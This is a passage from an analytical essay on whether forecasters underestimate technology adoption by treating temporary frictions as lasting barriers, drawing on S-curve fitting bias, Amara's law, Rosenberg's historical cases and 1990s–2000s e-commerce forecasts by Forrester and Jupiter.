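# Do Today's Frictions Make Forecasters Underestimate Technology Adoption?

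## What does it mean to mistake a temporary friction for a lasting barrier?

Technology forecasters estimate how widely people and firms will use something new, and by when. They usually do this while the technology is still expensive, unreliable or hard to fit into the way people already work, so every forecast includes a guess, often unstated, about how long those problems will last. In a February 1995 *Newsweek* column, excerpted in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database of early internet forecasts, the astrophysicist Clifford Stoll doubted that shopping would move online, partly because there was no trustworthy way to send money over the network. Secure payment arrived within a few years, and online shopping grew enormously.

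Many people conclude from such cases that forecasts are systematically too low when they treat today's limitations as permanent. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that forecasters who anchor on present AI systems will "dramatically underestimate" the pace and impact of later ones. That argument concerns what the systems will be able to do, not how soon organisations will use them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts disagree about whether the gap between performance in controlled settings and use in practice will close quickly or persist. There is evidence for both views. Coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release, while medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training.

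### When a friction binds

A *friction* is anything that makes a technology costlier, riskier or harder to use than you would expect from its core capability. In *Amara's Law* (Digitopoly, June 2026), the economist Shane Greenstein lists some ordinary ones that a new product meets inside a firm: procurement rules, compatibility checks, limits on training, and colleagues who like their routines.

A *binding friction* holds adoption below the level it would otherwise reach. Frictions can persist without binding. The designers of Encarta, an encyclopedia that families bought on disc, learnt from studying shoppers that a parent would spend at most three minutes with the product before deciding. They could not change this limit, so they chose pictures, sounds and video that would catch attention in the shop, and the encyclopedia sold well. Parents were still as impatient as before, but this no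 longer determined whether they bought it.

Whether a friction counts as temporary depends on the period a forecast covers. A *transient friction* stops limiting adoption within that period, because someone removes it, works around it or decides to put up with it, while a *durable friction* still limits adoption at the end. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, reports that electric power took forty years to spread fully through American factories, largely because owners had to redesign the building's layout and reassign tasks to make good use of it. That friction was durable for a ten-year forecast made in 1900 but transient for a forty-year one. Hall also reports the economic historian Paul David's explanation of why British farmers adopted the mechanical reaper later than American farmers. The machine was a fixed cost that paid off only on fields of a certain size, and hedgerows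 divided British farmland into small fields.

The *constant-friction assumption* is the belief, stated or implied, that today's friction will be as strong at the forecast date as it is now. Stoll stated it in a 1995 book, also excerpted in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, which said that no computer network could "ever" replace salespeople. Stoll was more careful about payments, allowing that digital cash might work someday but doubting that most people would prefer it to a cheque. More often, forecasters make the assumption by leaving something out. Ascher (2005), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, notes that the early Club of Rome models, which projected world pollution and resource use, included no response to either as they worsened. The assumption did not have to be stated, because the models had no term for changes in people's behaviour.

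The assumption is about how strongly a friction limits adoption, so a forecaster can reject it and still expect the friction to last. For example, someone who expected parents to remain impatient could still have forecast healthy sales for Encarta.

Hall points out that, at any given moment, potential adopters choose between adopting now and putting the decision off. The costs, above all the cost of learning, come at the start and cannot be recovered, while the benefits are uncertain and arrive over years, so there is value in waiting. A firm that is waiting looks the same in this year's figures as one that will never adopt, which makes it easy for a forecaster to mistake a delay for a lasting barrier.

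### Adoption, depth of use and the ceiling

*Adoption* is the share of people, firms or spending that uses a technology, and the answer can depend heavily on which of the three is counted. Plotted against time, the share usually traces an *S-curve*. It grows slowly while few people have the technology, quickly while most of the eventual users take it up, and slowly again as it nears its *ceiling*, the level at which the curve flattens. Griliches (1960) found this pattern almost everywhere that American farmers took up hybrid corn seed, with the fastest growth at about the halfway point, and also in the spread of combines and other farm machines. Electric motors followed the same pattern. According to Hall, they supplied about 4 per cent of manufacturing horsepower in the United States in 1898 and levelled off at around 90 per cent about 40 years later. The share presumably stopped short of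 100 per cent because a few specialised uses suited other kinds of motor.

Adoption S-curves differ greatly in speed. Clothes washers took more than forty years to go from a quarter of American households to three quarters, while video recorders took fewer than ten. This makes early forecasting difficult, because a technology at the start of a long rise and one close to a low ceiling both have a small, slowly growing share.

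Forecasting when a technology will be adopted is different from forecasting how far it will eventually spread. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) separated the two by describing each region's adoption curve with three numbers: when adoption began, how steeply it rose and where it stopped. Hybrid seed has to suit local conditions, and in some areas adoption began late because breeders had not yet developed a suitable variety or seed companies had not yet entered the market. A forecaster could not have inferred from that delay how many farmers would eventually plant hybrids.

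The difference also affects how forecast errors change over time. Suppose two forecasters both predict that 30 per cent of households will own a device in ten years, and the true figure is 60. The first thought 30 per cent was the ceiling. The second expected ownership to reach 90 per cent eventually but was wrong about when adoption would start. Both forecasts missed by 30 points, but the second forecaster's error will shrink as the years pass, while the first's may keep growing.

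*Depth of use* is how much adopters use a technology, as distinct from whether they use it at all. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) illustrates it with payment cards. The number of card transactions per person is the fraction of people who hold a card multiplied by the average number of transactions per holder, and traditional adoption measures capture only the fraction. They also count a company as an adopter whether one employee uses the technology or all of them do. Depth of use can matter a lot. The paper cites research on cotton mills around 1910 which found that how intensively mills used their spindles and looms explained most of the productivity gap between countries.

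Adoption and depth of use can also change separately over time. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo estimated the spread of 31 technologies across 139 countries over two centuries. The average delay before a technology reached a country fell from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 years for post-2000 ones. Yet developing economies still used technologies only about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced economies did. They also report that S-curves describe the share of adopters well but often fit poorly once the measure includes depth. So a friction may stop limiting whether firms adopt a technology but still limit how much they use it, and a forecaster can be right about adoption but badly wrong about depth of use.

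### A version of the claim that could turn out false

The claim must be stated so that evidence could refute it. One reasonable version is that forecasts assuming frictions will stay constant fall below actual adoption more often, or by more, than other forecasts do.

Identifying this mistake requires comparing forecasts that hold friction constant with both other forecasts and the actual outcome. If technology forecasts tend to be too low whatever they assume about friction, the cause is something else, perhaps a general caution about new things. A forecast that holds friction constant will necessarily be lower than an otherwise identical one that lets it ease, so only a comparison with the outcome can show whether it was too low.

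Other errors aside, a forecast that holds a friction constant comes out too low if the friction eases before the forecast date, about right if it stays the same, and too high if it tightens. The claim that today's frictions make forecasters underestimate adoption therefore assumes that frictions ease much more often than they tighten. Hall's survey contains some support for this assumption, since new technologies tend to improve as users gain experience and producers adapt them to more settings, so the benefits of adopting generally rise over time. But competition can also spur late improvements in an older technology, which can slow the arrival of its replacement. Hall gives the frequently used example of sailing ships, which became much more productive during the nineteenth century.

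Frictions that lasted would count against the claim, but only if they kept down the use of a technology. British hedgerows are one candidate. Video compression may offer another, since Greenstein describes negotiations among firms over formats such as H.264 and HEVC as the field's central problem for many years. However, long, tiresome negotiations do not by themselves show that fewer people used the technology.

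Some forecasts assumed that frictions would vanish and came out too high. They do not contradict the comparison as worded, because they did not hold friction constant, but they bear on it indirectly. Where such a forecast failed because the friction lasted, a forecaster who had held the friction constant would have come closer. A contributor to Fortune (2016) who studied corporate failures names the satellite-telephone venture Iridium and the online grocer Webvan among projects whose leaders came to treat assumptions as facts. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (2016) recounts an older example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's prediction in the 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took about forty. Simon was forecasting a capability and not its adoption, so the case is only loosely comparable, but it shows that forecasters can also err by expecting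 obstacles to fall on schedule.

The 1995 Blog's *‘The Internet? Bah!’* (2015) calls Stoll's column an online cult classic, and the column became one because it was so wrong. Sceptical forecasts that proved correct rarely become famous, so a collection of famous blunders will make the constant-friction assumption look worse than it is. A fair test should give the most weight to sets of forecasts assembled without regard to how they turned out.

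### Amara's law and the opposite error

*Amara's law*, the best-known rule about technology forecasts, covers part of the same ground. It holds that people tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates it to 1978, though Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, writes that the occasion is unclear and that colleagues remember it from the 1960s or 1970s. The computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider had already published much the same idea in 1965, calling it a "modern maxim".

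Licklider's version defined the short run as one year and the long run as five or ten. Amara's defines neither, which makes it hard to refute, because a defender can call any period in which forecasts ran high the short run. Its term "effect" also covers adoption, depth of use and economic consequences together. It is advice based on experience, and is not specific enough to be a statistical finding.

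Greenstein offers an explanation for both halves of the law. In the explanation for the first half, early forecasters underestimate friction rather than overestimate it. Engineers design a product in a setting where problems are clear and incentives are aligned, but progress slows when the product enters organisations whose departments have their own budgets and priorities. VideaHealth, for example, makes software that finds cavities in X-rays. Dentists welcomed that help, but the product sold because of its coloured overlays, which they could show to patients who might otherwise have left without treatment. Ascher describes a similar habit in environmental forecasting, where people who propose a new technology as the solution often underestimate the cost of the infrastructure and the time needed to change over.

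Greenstein explains the long-run error differently. People eventually overcome the frictions, and meanwhile thousands of firms experiment, copy one another and build the services the technology lacked. The combined result is larger than anyone could have predicted at the start. Greenstein attributes both errors to the same technologists, who focus on the invention and neglect the economy around it.

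Ignoring friction and treating it as permanent are opposite mistakes, but both can occur with the same technology because the first distorts short-term forecasts and the second distorts long-term ones. Suppose that 10 per cent of firms use some tool today, and that 60 per cent would use it if its frictions disappeared. The frictions hold back adoption for several years and then fade, while new uses for the tool raise that 60 per cent to 75 per cent. With these invented figures, the forecasts compare as follows.

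| Share of firms using the tool | After 3 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 12% | 75% |
| Forecast that ignores friction | 60% | 60% |
| Forecast that holds friction constant | 10% | 10% |

Ignoring friction leads to both of Amara's errors, with a forecast that is 48 points too high and later 15 points too low. A forecaster who instead holds friction constant is nearly right after three years but 65 points too low after twenty. The constant-friction assumption is more accurate here over a short horizon, and nothing in the first three years would reveal its flaw.

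Digital music went through something like this. MP3 compression made songs small enough to send over a network, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted them, but there were no licensing agreements or workable payment systems. Anyone who expected the industry to reorganise quickly was too early. Years of lawsuits and falling revenue followed, and Greenstein remarks that it would have been reasonable then to conclude that the technology's impact had been exaggerated. Two decades later, streaming had changed how people produce, find and pay for music. The same person could easily have overlooked the frictions at first and then, once disappointed, mistaken them for permanent barriers.

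According to a talk summary in McGee's Musings' *Paul Saffo on rules for forecasting* (2005), the forecaster Paul Saffo similarly observed that people overestimate the speed of change in the early stages and are equally likely to underestimate it later. If that is right, a study that pools two-year and twenty-year forecasts could find an average error near zero even though both groups were badly wrong.

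## Why would forecasters make this mistake?

Most adoption forecasts are made in one of two ways. Some forecasters consider what a technology can do and who would want it, then choose a number by judgement. Others fit an S-curve to the first few years of sales or user figures and extend it. Both methods can give forecasts that are too low, but for unrelated reasons, and someone fitting a curve can underestimate adoption without holding any belief about frictions.

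### Judging a technology by its first version

The economist Nathan Rosenberg (1996), in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, tried to explain why people so often misjudge inventions that already work. Rosenberg argued that new technologies start in a "very primitive condition" and find most of their uses through a long series of improvements. Someone looking at the first version therefore sees its frictions but almost none of the improvements.

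Firms spend heavily on those improvements. Rosenberg cites annual McGraw-Hill surveys in which about 80 per cent of research and development spending went on existing products and the rest on inventing new ones. Engineers will therefore usually be working on any obvious defect in a new product. However, existing products include the new product's rivals, which can also improve, as sailing ships did. The 80 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that frictions ease, but weaker evidence that a new technology gains on an old one.

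Rosenberg's clearest case is the computer. Before 1950 the prevailing view was that a handful of machines would probably meet world demand, and Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, rejected the idea of a large market. Rosenberg thinks Watson was not far wrong about the computer as it then existed. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, was more than 100 feet long and contained 18,000 vacuum tubes. A machine that needs that many tubes to work simultaneously is bound to break down often, and few organisations would ever have wanted one. Watson's mistake was to overlook the demand for computers that were far smaller, cheaper, faster and more reliable. This is close to a pure example of the constant-friction assumption, since his only error about the frictions was how long they would last.

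Rosenberg's second case, the aircraft gas turbine, has precise numbers but is less well established. In this account, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded in 1940 that a gas turbine was impractical for aircraft because it would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, while existing piston engines weighed slightly over one. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower, so the committee's estimate was almost forty times too high.

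Rosenberg took these figures at second hand from a Navy bulletin, and other records complicate the story. The committee's report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Investigation of possibilities of gas turbine for marine propulsion* (1940), was about ships. According to two US Navy officers, Simpson and Sawyer (1950), in *The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion*, the Navy had asked for the study, and the committee recommended a programme to build and test a turbine that could run continuously at 1,500 degrees Fahrenheit. Simpson and Sawyer put a destroyer's steam machinery at about 16 pounds per horsepower. A turbine weighing 15 pounds per horsepower would have been far too heavy for an aircraft but about as heavy as the machinery a warship already carried, which may be why the committee rejected it for aircraft and backed it for ships. If so, the committee did hold the turbine's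 weight constant for aircraft, but its members did not think the technology would stand still.

The laser was held back by the lack of good optical fibre. Charles Townes, who later won a Nobel Prize for this research, recalled that the patent department at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, at first refused to patent the laser because light waves had never mattered to communications. The lawyers had a point at the time, because a laser is of little use for telephone calls without optical fibre, and the fibre of the early 1960s was too crude. Fibre was the laser's *complement*, meaning a separate technology, service, skill or rule that an innovation needs before it is widely useful. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, while the first to use lasers and fibre, laid in 1988, carried 40,000.

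A missing complement is especially easy to mistake for a permanent friction, because work on the original invention can't remove it. The forecaster has to foresee a second invention and then its combination with the first. Rosenberg adds that a promising technology creates demand for its complements, so people look for them, but the time this takes varies widely. Cheap electricity in the 1880s led to an electrochemical industry almost at once, but the electric motor took much longer to develop.

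Some of Rosenberg's cases have little to do with friction. Guglielmo Marconi, who invented radio, expected its customers to be steamship companies, newspapers and navies sending private messages between two points. Howard Aiken, a computing pioneer, said as late as 1956 that it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine designed to solve differential equations also suited a department store's billing. Marconi could have imagined a wireless set that was cheap, light and perfectly reliable and still not have thought of broadcasting. These forecasts were too narrow because the forecasters had not thought of the main use, and assuming that frictions would ease would not have corrected them. A list of low forecasts will usually include both this error and the constant-friction assumption.

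The history of the video recorder suggests that people judge a technology's prospects better when they have better information about how quickly its frictions will ease. The American pioneers, RCA and Ampex, gave up before they had a usable product, while Matsushita and Sony went on to make thousands of small improvements in design and manufacturing. Rosenberg notes that some American developers had also seen the possibility of a mass market in homes. The crucial difference seems to have been that the Japanese firms were confident, from their own manufacturing experience, that they could cut the cost and raise the performance enough.

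Rosenberg calls this evidence "anecdotal", and because it comes from technologies that became important, it favours stories of forecasts that were too low. In a published reply, the economic historian Joel Mokyr pointed out that people had also expected too much. Half a century earlier, many had expected space travel to be common by the 1990s. Expectations for the gas turbine were also too high at first. By 1950, Simpson and Sawyer were complaining that "exaggerated publicity, extravagant predictions, and over-zealous enthusiasm" had soured engineers on it. Rosenberg's argument explains how a careful person can underestimate a technology, but not how often this happens compared with the opposite mistake.

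### Fitting a curve to the first few years

To project an S-curve, a forecaster needs a formula for it. The most common is the logistic curve:

Q(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here Q(t) is adoption at time t, L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate and t0 is the midpoint, when adoption reaches half the ceiling and growth starts to slow. Fitting the curve means choosing the L, k and t0 that bring it closest to the adoption figures so far.

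Early figures contain a lot of information about k but very little about L. Under this formula, adoption grows at the proportional rate k(1 − Q/L), which is close to k while Q is small compared with L, whatever the ceiling. With k = 0.3, a device that will eventually have 100 million users grows at 29.7 per cent a year when it has 1 million. If the ceiling were only 40 million, the rate would be 29.3 per cent. At 5 million users, the two rates are 28.5 and 26.3 per cent. To tell the ceilings apart, a forecaster would have to detect differences this small in sales figures that fluctuate from year to year.

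An error in the midpoint can also hide an error in the ceiling. Early on, the formula is approximately L × e^(k(t − t0)), so a lower L and an earlier t0 can nearly cancel out. Cutting the ceiling from 100 to 40 multiplies the early figures by 0.4. Moving the midpoint three years earlier multiplies them by e^0.9, or about 2.46. Together these changes multiply the early figures by about 0.98, so the wrong curve stays within about 2 per cent of the right one while both are still growing exponentially.

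The table shows both curves in millions of users. The forecaster makes the prediction ten years before the true midpoint, when the device has almost 5 million users.

| Years from the true midpoint | True curve (ceiling 100) | Fitted curve (ceiling 40, midpoint three years early) |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| −15 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| −10 (forecast made) | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| −5 | 18 | 14 |
| 0 | 50 | 28 |
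| +5 | 82 | 37 |
| +10 | 95 | 39 |

The largest gap up to the date of the forecast is 8 per cent, which a forecaster could easily put down to a bad year or a counting error. Five years after the true midpoint, the forecast is about 37 million and the true figure is about 82 million.

The example makes the forecaster's task easier by assuming that the logistic formula is correct. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes an S-curve that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and then begins to slow. Such curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 coincide at first, so even infinitely many error-free early observations could not distinguish them. The paper also points out that a technology's first users may be different kinds of people from the majority who adopt it later. If so, data on the first users may contain no information about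 where adoption will stop.

Uncertainty alone could make early ceiling estimates too high as often as too low, but marketing research provides evidence that they tend to be too low. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) repeatedly refitted the Bass model to data on twelve innovations, adding later observations each time. The model is an S-curve that separates people who adopt on their own initiative from people who imitate earlier adopters. When the number of adopters so far rose by 10 per cent, the estimated ceiling rose by roughly 5 per cent.

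A real market can grow for many reasons, such as a rising population, so Van den Bulte and Lilien also ran a simulation in which the model was exactly right and the true ceiling was fixed. The estimates drifted by about the same amount. In conditions typical of marketing work, the fit could underestimate the ceiling by 20 per cent and overestimate the strength of imitation by 30 per cent. The bias was worse with noisier data, fewer observations, and adoption further from its ceiling. Bemmaor and Lee later found, in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, that the estimates can drift in opposite directions depending on whether the true curve is skewed, so the drift that Van den Bulte and Lilien found is common but not universal.

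Wagenvoort (2026) simulated earlier stages of adoption in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, and found a much larger error. Wagenvoort generated artificial adoption histories from a logistic curve with random noise, cut them off at various stages, and fitted a curve to 50 years of data from each, with 10,000 simulations per condition. When the data stopped at 5 per cent of the true ceiling, the median estimates put the ceiling at about 0.4 of its true value and the midpoint about three years early, which are the errors in the table above. The middle half of the ceiling estimates ran from 0.2 to 0.55 of the true value, so overestimates were unusual. The bias lasted until the data covered 30 to 40 per cent of the curve.

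Those results come from a fitting method that matches the way Wagenvoort generated the noise. A more common method, non-linear least squares, fits the curve directly to the raw figures and gave quite different results. The median ceiling was again too low, at about 0.7 of the truth, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.2 to 20 times the truth. The median forecast fell below the true curve, but a few fits with extremely high ceilings pulled the mean forecast far above it. Whether forecasts run low therefore depends on whether we use the median or the mean. If a hundred analysts used this method on similar technologies, most of their forecasts could be too low while the average was much too high.

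Wagenvoort probably goes too far in treating the downward bias as a fundamental property of fitting S-curves to incomplete data. The bias appeared with several kinds of noise, but when errors were proportional to adoption, the estimates were roughly unbiased at a low noise level, and Wagenvoort raised the level to show the effect. With the Gompertz curve, an asymmetric relative of the logistic, the bias disappeared before adoption reached 20 per cent of the ceiling. A forecaster with a short series may not know which kind of noise or curve applies.

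Wagenvoort also offers the bias as a statistical explanation of Amara's law, the idea that people expect too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run. The bias explains the long-run half well. To explain the short-run half, the fitted growth rate would have to be too high, but it was about right in the main simulations, and the fitted curve in the table is never above the true one. Greenstein's view that engineers overlook the frictions inside organisations still better explains early over-optimism.

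### Can a better method recover the ceiling?

*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) considers a case where the Bass model is exactly right, the forecaster sees the time of each adoption, and only the eventual number of adopters, N, is unknown. It proves that even then, after m adoptions, the squared relative error of any unbiased estimate of N is, on average, at least of the order of N²/m³. For the error to become small, m has to be well above N^(2/3).

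For a product that will eventually have a million buyers, N^(2/3) is 10,000, only 1 per cent of the final total. Where adoption spreads mainly by imitation, the number of buyers multiplies at a steady rate for most of the way to the peak in new adoption. Going from one buyer to 10,000 takes four tenfold increases, and going to a million would take six, so the forecaster has to wait about two-thirds of the time until that peak. The wait is shorter when many people adopt independently of one another. Real forecasters work from yearly totals with errors in them, so they should expect to wait longer. Data on products sold by Amazon showed the same pattern.

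Wagenvoort proposes a correction that makes use of the two things early data do reveal, the growth rate and the amount of noise. It works like this:

1. Fit the curve in the usual way and keep the estimated growth rate and noise.
2. Generate many artificial histories with that growth rate and noise and a known ceiling, cut them off at different stages, and fit each one. This shows how far the estimated ceiling falls short at each stage.
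3. Work out which stage the real data most resemble, by comparing the time between the last observation and the estimated midpoint.
4. Divide the estimated ceiling by the shortfall for that stage, then refit the rest of the curve.

In the example above, the first fit gives a ceiling of 40 million. If fits to artificial histories cut off at the same stage give, on average, 0.4 of the true ceiling, the corrected estimate is 40 million / 0.4, or 100 million.

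In simulations with data up to 5 per cent of the ceiling, the correction raised the median estimate from 0.4 times the true ceiling to about the true value. But it could not add information missing from the data, and the estimates became more spread out, with the middle half between 0.6 and 1.25 times the true ceiling. The forecaster also has to know what kind of noise the data contain, and the method works less well when there is a lot of it. The main simulations used a noise level of 0.1, and the method already performed worse at 0.2. Wagenvoort also applied it to real data on solar power and electric cars, where the estimated noise was between about 0.36 and 0.52, and the electric-car series had only 15 observations. The correction can show that a naive fit may be far too low, but there is not yet much reason to trust it for forecasting.

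*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, describes a more modest remedy. It reports a study that tabulated the uncertainty in the logistic curve's three parameters by how much of the curve the data cover and how large the errors are. A forecaster who used these tables would publish a wide range instead of a single low number.

The other option is to use knowledge from outside the data. Baek and colleagues note that an estimate can escape their limit if it starts from an informed guess about the size of the market. That guess depends on the forecaster's judgement, which brings back all of Rosenberg's difficulties. An analyst who sets the ceiling L by counting the people who would accept today's price and faults has built the constant-friction assumption into it.

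### Telling a wrong belief from a poor fit

Forecasts can also be too low when nobody is adopting anything. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper that fitted a growth curve to COVID-19 cases and predicted a peak that October, with about 14 million infections in total. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many cases. Some of that error came from later waves that the model left out, but none of it could have come from misjudging how users respond to a product.

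For technologies, the best evidence is usually how the forecaster arrived at the number. Stoll gave reasons for doubting that people would shop online, and we can check each of them against what happened later. But if a forecaster published only a fitted curve, we can't tell from a low ceiling what they thought about the frictions, or whether they thought about them at all.

When a forecaster's reasoning is lost, a series of the same forecaster's predictions can help show whether they fitted a curve to past adoption or believed a friction was permanent. Fitted forecasts change with the data. The estimated ceiling rises as more people adopt, and the estimated midpoint tends to stay close to the date of the forecast, so each year the technology seems about to level off. Sandberg and colleagues found this in simulated epidemics, where the estimated turning point stayed near the present until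 the real one arrived. Someone who believes a friction is permanent has less reason to revise their forecast when sales rise. Watson's view depended on the size and unreliability of computers, so smaller and more reliable ones should have changed it more than a good year for orders.

This test can mislead. Peak oil forecasters have repeatedly predicted that world production would soon peak, as a poorly fitted curve might, but many of them also believed that extraction would soon become too expensive, and not all of them fitted curves. A forecaster may also raise an estimate a little each year after looking at sales and describe this as judgement.

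A more direct check is to redo the fit using only the data available at the time. Suppose the forecaster in the table had published a figure of 37 million for five years after the midpoint. An ordinary curve fit gives the same number, so we don't need a belief about frictions to explain the forecast. If the published figure had been 10 million, the fit would explain only part of the shortfall, and we could reasonably suspect that the forecaster expected some friction to last. The check works best early on, because the fitting bias in Wagenvoort's main simulations has mostly gone by the time adoption passes 30 to 40 per cent of its ceiling. A forecast that is still far too low after that needs another explanation.

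The two errors can also occur together. A logistic curve has a fixed ceiling, so if frictions ease and people who would never have bought the early version start buying, the true ceiling rises and the fitted curve leaves out the increase. The forecast is then too low both because the data were thin and because the formula held frictions constant. In Wagenvoort's simulations, there were no frictions to ease and the ceiling never moved, yet the typical early estimate was less than half the true figure. So a low forecast alone does not prove that the forecaster was wrong about frictions.

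## What did e-commerce forecasters predict, and what happened?

Online shopping is a good test of forecasts because a few research firms published dollar figures every year or two and often gave their reasons. Most of the forecasts below come from two American firms, Forrester Research and Jupiter Communications. The forecasts were too low in the mid-1990s, mostly too high between 1998 and 2005, and too low again in 2015.

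The apparent size of each error depends on what the forecaster counted. The official retail figures exclude online travel services, financial brokers and ticket agencies, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales 1st Quarter 2026* (2026). They count a sale as online if the buyer places the order or agrees the price over a network, even if the buyer pays another way. Forrester included travel, which was its largest category. Jupiter's definition was probably close to the Census Bureau's.

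In the table, "about" and "at least" mark rough calculations from Census shares. Some of the private counts are estimates that firms made before the year ended.

| Forecaster and date | Target year | Forecast | Census outcome (no travel) | Private count | What the forecast covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter, 1995 | 1998 | $3.1bn | $5.0bn | over $13bn | Consumer sales; travel unclear |
| Forrester, 1995 | 1998 | $2.3bn | $5.0bn | $7.8bn to over $13bn | Consumer sales; travel unclear |
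| Forrester, 1997 | 2000 | $7.2bn | at least $26bn | $44.8bn | Probably with travel |
| Jupiter, 1997 | 2000 | $15.6bn | at least $26bn | $28bn | Probably close to Census |
| Forrester, late 1998 | 2003 | $108bn, 6% of retail | $56bn, 1.7% | $95.7bn | With travel, without cars |
| Forrester, August 2000 | 2003 | $143.8bn | $56bn, 1.7% | $95.7bn | Probably with travel |
| Jupiter, August 2000 | 2003 | $86.3bn | $56bn, 1.7% | – | Probably close to Census |
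| Forrester, late 2000 | 2005 | $269bn | about $85–90bn | $172bn | Probably with travel |
| Jupiter, 2001 | 2005 | $104bn | about $85–90bn | – | Probably close to Census |
| Forrester, 2003 | 2008 | $229.9bn, 10% | 3.6% | – | With travel |
| Forrester, 2005 | 2010 | $329bn, 13% | 4.2–4.6% | – | With travel |
| Forrester, 2015 | 2019 | $480bn | 10.5%, at least $490bn | – | Close to Census |

### Payment, salespeople and the first forecasts

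In the February 1995 *Newsweek* column, excerpted in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, Stoll wrote that a local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet in a month. Besides the payment problem, Stoll blamed the lack of "a most essential ingredient of capitalism: salespeople". In the book of the same year, also in the database, Stoll added that a network address does not correspond to a physical place, so a shopper could not know who was at the other end. Stoll quoted Bill Cheswick, a programmer at AT&T, who thought these were "just technical details that can and are being fixed".

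Cheswick was right about payment, and parts of the solution already existed. Netscape's browser, released in December 1994, could encrypt a card number on its way to the shop. US law limited a credit-card holder's liability for fraudulent charges to $50, so banks and merchants carried most of the risk. From 1999, PayPal let people pay strangers without giving them a card number. Cheswick had expected digital cash to solve the problem, but it turned out not to be necessary.

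Shoppers also worked around the problem by paying offline. *The Emerging Digital Economy II*, a US Department of Commerce report (Henry, Cooke and colleagues, 1999), cites an estimate that in 1998 consumers ordered and paid for $11 billion of purchases online, and ordered more than $15 billion worth online but paid some other way. The auction site eBay, for example, accepted cheques and money orders. Payment may therefore have held back online shopping less than Stoll supposed, even before most people trusted paying online.

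The lack of salespeople mattered less for some products than Stoll expected. By the end of 1998, Dell was selling more than $14 million of computers a day through its website, although customers completed some of those orders by telephone.

Forrester and Jupiter expected more e-commerce than Stoll did, but their forecasts were still too low. In 1995, Jupiter projected $3.1 billion in consumer e-commerce for 1998, and Forrester projected $2.3 billion. The writer Evan Schwartz, whose 1999 list of bad internet predictions appears in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, put the actual figure at more than $13 billion. By his figure, actual sales were between four and six times the forecasts.

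Schwartz's figure probably exaggerates the miss. It matches the result of a survey described in ClickZ's *Internet Retailing Expected to Hit $13 Billion in Revenue*, in which the trade association Shop.org and the Boston Consulting Group surveyed 127 online retailers. The survey covered all of North America and counted the stockbroker Charles Schwab as a retailer. The U.S. Census Bureau later put American online retail sales in 1998 at $5.0 billion, or 0.2 per cent of all retail. Jupiter's forecast was 38 per cent below that and Forrester's was 54 per cent below. Both forecasts were too low by either measure, but the size of the error is much less certain than Schwartz's list suggests.

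Forrester's and Jupiter's 1997 forecasts for 2000 were also too low. Forrester expected online sales of $7.2 billion and Jupiter $15.6 billion. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026), a FRED series of Census data, shows that online sales averaged about 0.9 per cent of retail sales in 2000. Total retail sales had been $2.87 trillion the year before, according to Multichannel Merchant's *Electronic Catalog*, so online sales must have reached at least $26 billion. Jupiter's estimate of actual sales in 2000 was $28 billion, so its definition was probably close to the Census Bureau's.

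These misses are unusually informative because both firms explained them to a reporter. In *Online sales on the rise* (Richtmyer, 2000), Forrester analyst Christopher Kelley attributed much of the growth to the falling price of computers and internet access. If someone had predicted in 1997 that PCs would cost $500 and that access would be free, Kelley said, "nobody would have believed you". Kelley came close to admitting the constant-friction assumption, but he was explaining an embarrassing miss afterwards and had a reason to blame something nobody could have foreseen.

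Other evidence also suggests that the cost of access mattered. Henry and colleagues report that people in various countries cited it more often than any other obstacle to buying online, including worries about card fraud. Many Japanese users complained about the cost of local calls, while most Americans paid a flat monthly rate.

Jupiter's director of forecasting, Vipul Patel, explained the low forecast differently, saying that the firm preferred "relatively sober, conservative forecasts" and had not expected internet companies to spend so much on marketing. This general caution about new things would have made the forecast low whatever Jupiter believed about frictions.

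### The forecasts of the boom

In late 1998 Forrester forecast that more than 40 million American households would spend $108 billion online in 2003, or 6 per cent of consumer retail spending. Internet News' *Travel, Online Retail Will Be a $108 Billion Business by 2003* reported that the firm expected sales to soar "as consumers overcome their security and privacy concerns". Forrester expected the friction that Stoll had stressed to fade, and its forecast was too high. The U.S. Census Bureau recorded $56 billion of online retail sales for 2003, or 1.7 per cent of all retail sales.

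Forrester's 6 per cent forecast and the 1.7 per cent outcome differ mostly because they use different definitions. If $108 billion was 6 per cent of retail, Forrester was dividing by about $1.8 trillion, while the Census total for 2003 was about $3.3 trillion. Forrester's figure also included nearly $30 billion of travel. The remaining $78 billion was about 40 per cent above the Census outcome. In August 2003 Forrester put that year's online sales, including travel, at $95.7 billion, so on its own definition the 1998 forecast was 13 per cent too high.

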